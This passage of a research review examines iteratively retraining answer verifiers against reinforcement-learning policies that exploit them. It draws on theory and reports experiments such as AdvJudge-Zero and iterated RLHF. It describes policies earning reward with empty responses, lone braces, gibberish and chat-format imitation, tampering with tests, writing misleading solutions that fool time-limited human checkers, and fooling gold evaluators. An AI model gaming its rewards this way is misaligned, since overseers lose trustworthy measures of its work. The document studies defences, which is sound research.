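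Another difference is that Littlestone's learner receives the correct label after every answer, while the loop audits only accepted rollouts. Learning theorists call learning from this kind of partial feedback apple tasting, because a person has to bite an apple to find out whether it is bad. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) studies a version in which an adversary presents each example and reveals its true label only if the learner accepts it. A verifier that wrongly rejects a correct answer would therefore receive no correction and could repeat the error forever.

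To avoid this, the verifier can accept an answer whenever any remaining candidate accepts it. It then never rejects a correct answer, and each false positive eliminates at least one candidate. But with 1,024 candidates, this again guarantees only that the verifier makes at most 1,023 mistakes. Auditing some rejected rollouts as well would let the engineer use the majority vote.

Littlestone adds that his bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, because an adversary may choose the order of the examples. A verifier could judge the same easy answers correctly for 10,000 steps and make its last three mistakes after that. Several exploits may therefore remain even after a long period without mistakes.

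### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they later receive. Its main example is a bank that scores loan applicants, who then adjust their finances to get better scores. The bank retrains on the new applications, the applicants adjust again, and so on. In the retraining loop, the verifier corresponds to the bank's model and the policy to the applicants.

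Let $\theta$ be the verifier's weights and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of labelled rollouts from a policy trained against it. Each round fits the next verifier to the rollouts that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr]$$

The theorem requires a smooth loss, whose gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the weights or the data. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ in every direction. Finally, if the verifier's weights change by some distance, the distribution of rollouts may change by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the distribution by how far, on average, one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other.

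Under these conditions, each round multiplies the distance between any two verifiers by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable verifier $\theta_{PS}$, and it comes within a distance $\delta$ after

$$t \ge \frac{1}{1 - \varepsilon\beta/\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\rVert}{\delta}$$

rounds. With a factor of 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable verifier. To cut the distance to 1% of its starting value, the formula gives $2 \ln 100 \approx 9.2$, or ten rounds. Seven halvings are actually enough, because the formula is slightly loose. The next table gives both counts for larger factors.

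| Factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ | Rounds according to the formula | Rounds if the distance shrinks by exactly this factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 47 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 461 | 459 |
| 1 or more | No guarantee | No convergence |

A verifier is stable if no other verifier has a lower loss on the rollouts of the policy trained against it. That loss can be above zero, so stability is convergence only in the first of the three senses. The checker in the sphere example was stable even though 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

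The gentle-response condition fails when the policy jumps to a new exploit. Suppose the verifier gives a lone brace a score of 0.51 and gibberish 0.49, and the policy writes whichever scores higher. Retraining on braces changes the scores to 0.49 and 0.51. The old and new pairs of scores are only 0.028 apart, but the policy's entire output has changed from braces to gibberish. If the distance between these outputs is 1, $\varepsilon$ has to be at least 35. The closer the two scores are, the larger $\varepsilon$ has to be, so no finite value works in every case.

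Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of what happens next. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining fits the last outcome perfectly, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0, always with the maximum squared error of 1. A constant prediction of ½ would have an error of only 0.25. The random blocking in the patching game is a similar compromise that plain retraining does not find.

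The other assumptions don't fit the loop well either. The loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its weights, and without strong convexity retraining can fail to converge however little the data change in response to the model. Weight decay adds some convexity, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) warns that adding enough to bring the factor below 1 may remove the useful stable points. A penalty so strong that the verifier never changes would satisfy the theorem but correct none of the verifier's errors.

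They also prove that a better retraining schedule can't solve the problem in general. When the factor is only slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. This result applies to the worst case, so a particular loop may still settle quickly.

The theorem also assumes that training against the same verifier always leads to the same rollouts. A policy that continues training from its current weights breaks this assumption, because its behaviour depends on all the verifiers it has trained against. Restarting the policy from the base model in every round would satisfy the assumption but require a lot of compute.

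Mixing in data that doesn't depend on the policy makes the condition easier to meet. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share $\alpha$ of the data doesn't react to the model, the factor is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. Giving a fixed set of labelled responses half the weight in the loss would similarly reduce a factor of 1.5 to 0.75. Mixing doesn't help with a true jump, because the sensitivity is unlimited and halving it doesn't make it finite.

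### Training on the rollouts of every round

A verifier trained on the labelled rollouts from every round so far has a guarantee that holds even if the rollouts change suddenly between rounds. The guarantee comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). In imitation learning, a program that learns to drive from an expert's laps gets few examples from the edge of the track, so it doesn't learn how to recover when it drifts there. A verifier trained only on ordinary solutions has a similar problem, because few of them consist of a lone brace.

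In DAgger, the learner acts, and an expert then labels each situation it reached with the action to take. The algorithm adds these labelled examples to all the earlier data and retrains the learner on the whole collection. In a racing game, training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls from the track, but a program trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 iterations of about 1,000 labelled examples each.

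In the loop, the audit replaces the expert and the replay set is the growing collection. Let $V_i$ be the verifier in round $i$ and $\ell_i$ the average loss on rollouts from the policy trained against it. Ross and colleagues rely on learning methods that guarantee

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(V_i) \;\le\; \min_{V}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(V) + \gamma_N$$

where $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows. The left side is the average loss of the verifiers on the rollouts they actually had to judge, and the minimum on the right is the loss of the best single verifier in hindsight. This holds even if an adversary chooses the data in each round, so the policy may jump between exploits as abruptly as it likes.

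The guarantee is only useful if one verifier can handle the exploits from all rounds. In the patching game with full memory, a verifier that blocks all $K$ exploits has zero loss, and the average loss shrinks towards zero over the rounds. If there are two exploits and a verifier can block only one, the best single verifier is wrong in half of the rounds. A verifier that always blocks the exploit that has appeared most often is wrong in every round, because the policy uses the other one. The gap between their error rates stays at one half, so keeping past data does not help a verifier that lacks the capacity to fit it.

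Ross and colleagues close the gap by assuming a strongly convex loss, which a neural network again doesn't have. Their result also applies to the best verifier in the sequence, which may not be the last, so an engineer using it should keep every version and compare how each one did on rollouts from its own policy.

Small audits weaken the guarantee further. With $m$ labelled samples in each of $N$ rounds and a loss of at most 1, sampling error can add as much as $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(mN)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For 200 random rollouts in each of ten rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.055, so an exploit in 2% of rollouts would be well within the margin.

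### Cycles when both models change in small steps

Updating the verifier at every step avoids long rounds of training against a fixed verifier, but small updates can also cycle instead of converging. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies this problem in generative adversarial networks, where a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Its simplest example has one parameter for each model, $\theta$ for the generator and $\psi$ for the discriminator. In a loose analogy to the retraining loop, $\theta$ is how much longer the policy's answers are than they should be, and $\psi$ is how strongly the verifier penalises length.

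If the answers are too long, the penalty grows and the policy shortens them. When they reach the right length, the penalty is at its strongest, so the policy keeps shortening them. The verifier then reverses its penalty, and the policy lengthens the answers past the right length. With infinitely small updates, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant, so the two models circle the solution at a fixed distance. If both models take finite steps at the same time, the distance grows, by 64% over 100 steps in a linear version with a step size of 0.1.

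A small penalty on the discriminator's slope turns the circle into an inward spiral. Mescheder and colleagues prove this for more realistic networks too, but only when training starts close enough to the solution. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) finds that training with a newer loss function also circles without a penalty and converges locally with one.

The loop has an advantage over these networks because its labels describe correctness. A discriminator learns to reject everything the generator produces, even a perfect image, so nothing makes it stop changing when the generator succeeds. An audited verifier learns to accept the policy's correct answers, and if it could also fit all the labels, nothing would push it away from the right solution. Cycling is a more serious concern when the labels depend on who wrote the response, as they do for the reward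 model mentioned earlier, which learns to tell expert demonstrations from an agent's behaviour.

The relative speed of the updates also matters. The Wasserstein GAN converges if its discriminator trains to completion after each generator update, but generally not if the discriminator takes only a fixed number of small steps. By analogy, a verifier might be more stable if the engineer retrained it fully after each small change in the policy. In the patching game, however, the policy moves all the way to a new exploit before the engineer retrains the verifier.

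### What a KL penalty restores

In their loan simulation, Perdomo and colleagues keep the response gentle by making it costly for applicants to change their finances. If that cost doubles, the applicants change half as much. A penalty on the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy has a similar effect. If the policy maximises its expected reward minus $\tau$ times the divergence, the best policy for a given prompt is

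$$\pi(o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{r(o)/\tau}$$

where $r(o)$ is the reward of response $o$. Suppose two exploits are equally common in the reference policy, and the verifier gives them rewards of 0.55 and 0.45. Of the rollouts that use either exploit, the share using the better-paid one is 52.5% if $\tau = 1$, 73% if $\tau = 0.1$, and almost 100% if $\tau = 0.01$. If retraining swaps the two rewards, the policy with the strongest penalty barely changes, and the one with the weakest switches almost completely.

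The penalty can't smooth out a jump in the reward itself. When a verifier accepts everything that scores above 0.5, a drop in score from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the reward from 1 to 0, whatever the value of $\tau$. Fractional rewards like Cooper's avoid that jump.

A strong penalty also prevents much of the learning. If the reference policy solves a problem 5% of the time, training with $\tau = 1$ and a perfect verifier would raise that rate to only 12.5%. With $\tau = 0.1$ the rate would rise to 99.9%, but the policy would also be more sensitive to changes in the verifier.

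Correct answers and exploits that earn a reward of 1 are both weighted by the same factor, $e^{1/\tau}$, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time and writes a lone brace once in a million responses, braces will make up about five in a million accepted answers. On a problem it never solves, where every response except the brace is rejected, the brace would make up about 2% of responses if $\tau = 0.1$ and 99.8% if $\tau = 0.05$. These figures describe the best policy for unnormalised rewards, and GRPO's advantages would change them. But the penalty protects least on the hardest problems, and Moya and colleagues prove that it can't guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers.

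All of this assumes that the reference policy stays fixed. Hong and colleagues' algorithm for Cooper resets the reference to the current policy at the start of every iteration. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each iteration, but not over the whole run. If the policy takes only one gradient step between resets, the penalty has no effect, because its gradient is zero when the two policies are identical.

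## How many rounds experiments needed, and whether new exploits appeared

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on mathematics problems that collects false positives during reinforcement learning and retrains the verifier on them for several rounds. The closest experiments repeatedly retrain a reward model, verifier or judge, mostly in other settings. Two of them report that the gains levelled off after two or three rounds. There is much less evidence on whether the policy started using new exploits.

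*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* ran four rounds on general chat instructions. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to attack a reward model, then retrained the reward model on the successful attacks. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers against deliberately misleading solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) built three successive versions of a judge for models that explain and choose actions in driving and robot navigation. They call their system VeriFine.

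| Experiment | What the researchers retrained | Rounds | Policy between rounds | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | Reward model, from the same starting weights each time | 4 | Restarted, continued or averaged, depending on the run | Levelled off after round 3 |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Reward model, from scratch | 2 | Not trained between rounds; a separate policy wrote the attacks | Minimal after round 2 |
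| Zhou and colleagues | The judge's scoring rubric, and a smaller model that imitates the judge | 3 | Restarted from the same base | 9.5, 2.1 and 3.5 points on a reasoning score |

### How quickly the gains shrank

The policy in the iterated RLHF experiments had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges and defined the true reward. In each round, the researchers collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

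After one round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive at that distance. A small gap between training reward and true reward remained with every design the researchers used.

The two rewards also diverged again within each round. They agreed best while the policy's responses resembled the reward model's training data, and less well as the policy moved further from it. Retraining therefore let the policy improve more before the two rewards diverged, but it never prevented the divergence.

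Bukharin and colleagues worked with larger models. They trained an attacking policy, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and rewarded it for responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better. Adding more made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

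The experiments ended after two rounds because the attack had stopped working. In tests on real preference data, policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. In the simulated setting, policies' highest true reward rose only slightly. The main benefit was a longer period of safe training, but the method used about three times as much compute.

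The two-round figure applies to only one attack. That attack looks for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it can't find a response that both overrate. A different attack might have succeeded for more rounds.

Kirchner and colleagues trained three kinds of model in turn: small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" policy to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" policy to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. As training progressed, the verifier became more robust to attack and the helpful policy became more accurate, but people with limited time became worse at judging the sneaky policy's solutions. Audits may therefore become harder in later rounds, although checking a final answer against a reference should be affected less than checking a whole solution.

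The VeriFine results show most clearly how gains can differ between rounds. The table gives the driving policies' scores. The trajectory errors measure how far the car's predicted path is from its real one, on average and for the best of six predictions.

| Judge supplying the reward | Reasoning score | Average error | Best-of-six error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 68.05 | 2.139 m | 1.049 m |
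| First version | 77.51 | 2.177 m | 1.106 m |
| Second version | 79.61 | 2.139 m | 1.078 m |
| Third version | 83.13 | 2.117 m | 1.029 m |

The first judge improved the reasoning score by more than the other two revisions combined. But the policy trained against it predicted paths slightly less accurately than the base policy, possibly because the judge rewarded convincing explanations that didn't help with driving. Only the third policy beat the base policy on every measure. Scores from a separate, fixed judge, which compared the explanations with human-written ones, also rose from 60.56 for the base policy to 67.30 with the first judge and 71.61 with the third.

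Every VeriFine policy started from the same base and had the same training budget, so the first-round policy is a fair control for the later ones. But each round also changed which training examples the system selected, which means the comparison can't separate the effect of a better judge from that of better examples.

### Restarting the policy and keeping old data

The iterated RLHF experiments also provide direct evidence on whether to restart the policy after an update. The researchers compared restarting from the original fine-tuned model, continuing from the latest policy, and starting from a weighted average of two sets of weights:

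$$w_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,w_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,w_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

Here $w_{k-1}^{\text{start}}$ and $w_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$ are the policy's weights at the start and end of the previous round. With $\eta = 1$, training continues from the latest policy.

Restarting was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the latest weights exploited the reward model again in the second round, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their responses had become less varied by then, so training had less to select from. Restarted policies, using the same method of combining preference data, improved in every round. Averaging improved results steadily overall but could not fix the worst runs.

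These results support going back to an earlier policy after a collapse, though the researchers didn't test returning to a checkpoint from the middle of a round. Restarting also discards whatever the policy has learned. That is a bigger loss in mathematics, where a policy may take hundreds of steps to become competent, than in a chat experiment with a very small model.

A restart removes an exploit only if the starting model hasn't already learned it. Gupta and Joshi describe coding experiments in which researchers first fine-tuned six models on examples from another model. Only 1.2% of the examples contained test tampering, yet two of the six models began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the examples by true reward prevented this. Engineers who use rollouts from an exploited policy to prepare a new starting model should filter them the same way.

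The iterated RLHF study also compared ways of reusing old preference data. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked best, but by round four this meant using four times as much data as training only on the latest round. When the researchers sampled from all rounds and kept the total size fixed, the advantage over using only the latest data was small.

The benefit therefore seems to have come more from having extra labels than from preserving old examples. A replay set can still be useful for an answer verifier, because a verifier that no longer rejects a lone brace needs an example of one, whereas a chat reward model can improve from almost any extra comparison.

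Averaging the scores of the old and new reward models worked no better than using only the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, averaging performed almost as well as training on all the data by the fourth round.

### How far these results apply to answer verifiers

The number of rounds is the least transferable result, because a round could be 6,000 steps of PPO in one experiment and a search for 1,000 attacks in another. The number needed also depends on how many distinct weaknesses the verifier has and how many each retraining fixes, which will differ between a chat reward model and a verifier that sees the reference answer.

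The iterated RLHF results probably make retraining look easier than it would be in practice. The model that labelled the data also defined the true reward, so its labels were correct by definition, whereas the audits in the verifier loop will contain errors.

In other respects, an answer verifier should be easier to repair, because checking whether a response matches a reference answer is a much narrower task than predicting whether people would like it. A program can also generate many examples with known labels, so the engineer doesn't have to infer that a response is bad from two models' disagreement.

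Bukharin's attacks exposed different weaknesses in three large reward models. One overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated text without punctuation. Most attacks on one model did not work on the others. Retraining a verifier from scratch could likewise remove its old weaknesses and introduce new ones.

### One repair tested on mathematics

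*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025; accepted at NeurIPS 2026) contains the most direct test of a repaired verifier on mathematics. The result mentioned earlier, in which five of ten runs collapsed, comes from the same paper. The researchers repaired the judge only once, before training the policy.

The judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which compares a response with the reference answer and replies yes or no. Li and colleagues collected short inputs that language models wrongly accept and built 10,000 training examples, half of them correct answers. They fine-tuned a small set of additional weights in the judge on these examples, a process they call hardening. This resembles the repair that produced Master-RM, but they also trained policies against the hardened judge.

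Each policy started as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and was trained with GRPO for 500 steps, producing 8,000 rollouts. The policies were not shown the collected inputs. Each combination of judge and dataset had ten runs.

| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that collapsed | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
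| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Accepted rollouts that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| All rollouts that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

"Collapse" here means at least 200 false positives in a run, or 2.5% of its rollouts. That threshold is much lower than the level reached in the takeovers described earlier. In two of the three collapsed runs on GSM8K, about 80% of accepted answers were still correct. In the third, the judge wrongly accepted 5,629 rollouts and the policy ended up writing nothing.

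The collapse counts alone are moderately strong evidence on MATH and weak evidence on GSM8K that the hardened judge is better. If the two judges were equally good, a difference at least as large as the five collapses against zero on MATH would occur about 3% of the time, and one at least as large as the three against zero on GSM8K about 21% of the time. The false-positive counts for individual runs are stronger evidence, because hardening clearly lowered them on both datasets. Ten runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

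The measure of correctness is rough. It accepted any response that matched the reference answer numerically or contained it anywhere, so a response containing 12 could pass when the reference was 2. Li and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare the two conditions.

Across both datasets, the judge's false approvals of empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74. On MATH, its false approvals of text that imitates chat formatting fell from 33 to 1. The hardening examples had focused on such formatting, so the judge seems to have generalized from them to rejecting empty responses.

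In the published totals, non-empty false positives fell from about 1,600 to about 610 across the 20 runs for each judge. This is a rough indication that the policy didn't replace the empty response with another exploit on a similar scale. But about nine in ten of the remaining false positives were non-empty, and the results don't show whether these were scattered errors or the start of a new exploit.

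Hardening didn't prevent every failure. In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the policy's final responses averaged fewer than 30 words, and in one GSM8K run they were empty. The judge rejected nearly all of these responses, so the policy had broken down without earning much reward.

Tests on another judge, Omni-Judge, suggest that the variety of the hardening examples matters more than their number. The researchers sorted the collected inputs into nine types, fine-tuned the judge on different selections, and tested whether it still accepted inputs found on other model families.

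| Inputs used for hardening | Questions with at least one wrong acceptance | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.5–100% |
| All 265, sampled without regard to type | 32.3% | 100% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each type | 10.0% | 100% |
| 10, spread across the types | 4.0% | 100% |
| 5, one from each of five types | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 50, with most of the additions from two types | 99.9% | 100% |

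The researchers did only one training run on each of the smaller selections, so the exact ranking may not hold. A Qwen-based judge showed almost no difference between selections. Still, the results are a reason to balance a replay set by type of exploit, though balancing has not yet shown a benefit during reinforcement learning.

### What a search finds and what a policy finds

Gupta and Joshi report that after hardening, a fresh search still found inputs that the judges wrongly accepted at rates of 8.75% to 31%. Li and colleagues' paper confirms these figures, but the search ran on two other language models. Li and colleagues then tried the 3,954 new inputs it found on the hardened judges, and counted a question as a failure if a judge wrongly accepted any one of them.

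The figure was 10.25% for the judge used in the reinforcement learning experiments, compared with 0.42% in an earlier test on unfamiliar inputs, so hardening had left more weaknesses than that test suggested. When the researchers searched two of the hardened judges directly, they found no successful inputs in 50 tries on one and 807 on the other.

Neither kind of search predicts a policy's behavior well. The next table compares search results on MATH with the outcome of training a policy against the same judge.

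| Judge | MATH questions on which a searched input worked | Outcome of policy training on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, before hardening | 99.4% | No collapse |
| general-verifier | 0.0% | All 5 runs collapsed |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before hardening | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, after hardening | 13% | None of 10 runs collapsed |

Omni-Judge had many weaknesses, but the small policy never wrote the text that triggered them. Omni-Judge rejected the policy's empty and poorly formed responses, so they earned no reward.

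The searched inputs almost never fooled general-verifier, the verifier that gave good results in experiments by Huang's group. In these runs, however, about half of all rollouts were false positives. The policy often ran out of space before giving an answer, and the verifier supplied the missing answer while writing out its reasoning, then approved the response. A policy can discover this weakness just by writing too much.

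An engineer therefore shouldn't stop auditing just because a search found nothing. Finding inputs that the policy is very unlikely to produce isn't enough reason to halt training either. The policy's own rollouts remain the best evidence of what it can exploit.

That evidence also depends on the policy, because the repair experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a stronger one might write text that the small one never produced. In three MATH runs against the original judge, a 7-billion-parameter policy produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for a collapse. It solved more problems correctly and relied less on exploits. Li and colleagues did not report training that policy against the hardened judge, so the repair's benefit for a larger policy is unknown.

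### Exploits that also fool the evaluator

A stronger judge can also make exploitation harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study outside mathematics in which policies exploited judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning first. With judges that reasoned, the policy's outputs fooled both the judge supplying the reward and the stronger "gold" judge evaluating the results. The policy achieved an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

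This is the blind spot described earlier, in which an exploit works on both the verifier and the model that checks it. If the retraining loop shares this blind spot, each round could replace exploits the labeller can recognise with ones it can't. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, a rule-based check can allow evaluation without a language model.

### Whether patching can keep up

There is a general argument that repairs of this kind must eventually fail. A policy maximises whatever reward it receives, and a verifier with a patch, a monitor or a second model added is still a single imperfect reward. Honest solving remains the best strategy only if no other response earns more. There are too many possible responses for an engineer to block every exploit, and more computing power lets the policy explore more responses.

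The policy also gets far more feedback than the verifier. With 256 rollouts per step, it receives 25,600 verdicts in 100 steps, while an audit over the same period might give the verifier 200 labels. Training the verifier adversarially doesn't remove this imbalance, because a person or another system still has to determine which new answers are correct.

The argument concerns the best possible response, but training can reinforce only the responses that a real policy samples. A repair can therefore succeed if the remaining exploits are harder to reach than honest solutions. If an exploit appears in one rollout in a million and this rate stays constant, the chance that it appears at least once is 0.8% in a run of 8,000 rollouts, about 12% in 128,000, and more than 99.99% in ten million.

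Even when an exploit does appear, it competes with correct answers. In the simplest model from Moya and colleagues, whichever of the two is already more common gains on the other. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time and uses an exploit 0.1% of the time, correct answers gain on the exploit. If the policy never solves the problem, there are no correct answers to compete with the exploit.

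The evidence so far fits this reply better than the general argument. The small policy didn't find Omni-Judge's weaknesses. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the model that could solve enough of the easier problems did not return to tampering. In the coding experiments on inherited tampering, only two of eight models learned to tamper without first seeing examples.

But this evidence comes from short runs with small models. Larger runs will find rarer exploits, and engineers tend to train on harder problems as the policy improves, so honest solving no longer competes with the exploits. The evidence is a good reason to repair a verifier for a particular run, but it doesn't guarantee that the same repairs will hold for a more capable policy. Repairs may also leave old triggers in place. Policies trained with a trusted checker only some of the time kept a trigger even as they learned to answer correctly.

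### The missing experiment

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and counted only seven that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. Each covered one task or a few models. The defences included hardening a judge, using a trusted checker on some steps, and replacing a logic checker with one that tests the underlying rule. As Gupta and Joshi describe them, none of the seven repeatedly retrained a verifier on the policy's latest exploits. They do not include Cooper, which updates its verifier continuously but not on the policy's false positives.

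Testing the loop properly would require at least four arms, all with the same starting policy and number of training steps.

| Arm | Verifier | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The original verifier throughout | Measures how much the policy exploits an unrepaired verifier |
| Repaired once | Retrained after round 1, then frozen | Separates the effect of later rounds from that of the first repair |
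| Extra data | Retrained each round on the same number of ordinary labelled responses | Separates the effect of the false positives from that of more data |
| Full loop | Retrained each round on audited false positives and a replay set | Tests the proposed method |

Five rounds would go well past the point where gains levelled off in the earlier experiments. Each round should last about 500 steps, long enough for the slower exploits described earlier to appear. The main comparison should restart the policy every round, and a smaller set of runs should continue from the latest weights.

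If half of the runs with a frozen verifier collapse and a tenth of those with a repaired verifier do, an experiment needs about 20 runs per arm, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers would also need a reliable measure of true reward. They could choose problems with integer answers in a fixed format and score every rollout with a strict rule-based checker, without letting the verifier model use it. The loop should receive labels for only about 200 rollouts per audit, as it would in practice. People should also check a sample of the strict checker's verdicts.

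Someone who doesn't know which arm each rollout came from should then sort the false positives into types, such as empty responses, stock phrases, gibberish, near misses and unfinished answers, with a separate category for anything new. If the overall exploit share stays the same while the types change, the policy is moving to new exploits. If old types return, the verifier is losing its earlier fixes. A falling share with no new types would be good evidence that the retraining loop works.

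Scoring every round's rollouts with every version of the verifier would provide more detail. Let $V_i$ be the verifier used in round $i$, and let

$$M_{ij} = P(V_i \text{ accepts a rollout} \mid \text{the rollout is wrong and comes from round } j)$$

When $i$ is greater than $j$, the verifier has already trained on examples from round $j$, so $M_{ij}$ should be close to zero on held-out examples. If it rises in later versions, the verifier is forgetting. When $i$ is less than $j$, $M_{ij}$ shows whether a new exploit would have worked on an older verifier. If the first verifier also accepts an exploit from round three, the weakness was probably there from the start, but if it rejects the exploit, retraining may have created the weakness.

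A small version looks feasible. Each four-round run of the iterated RLHF experiment took about 53 hours on one A100 GPU, including scoring. At that rate, 80 runs would take about 4,200 GPU-hours, and adding a fifth round to each would increase the total by roughly a quarter. Long mathematical solutions and larger models would take much more GPU time.

The experiment would still need at least one larger policy and a model from outside the Qwen family. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In the tampering experiments, Llama-3.1-8B did not learn an exploit that Qwen models of similar size learned.
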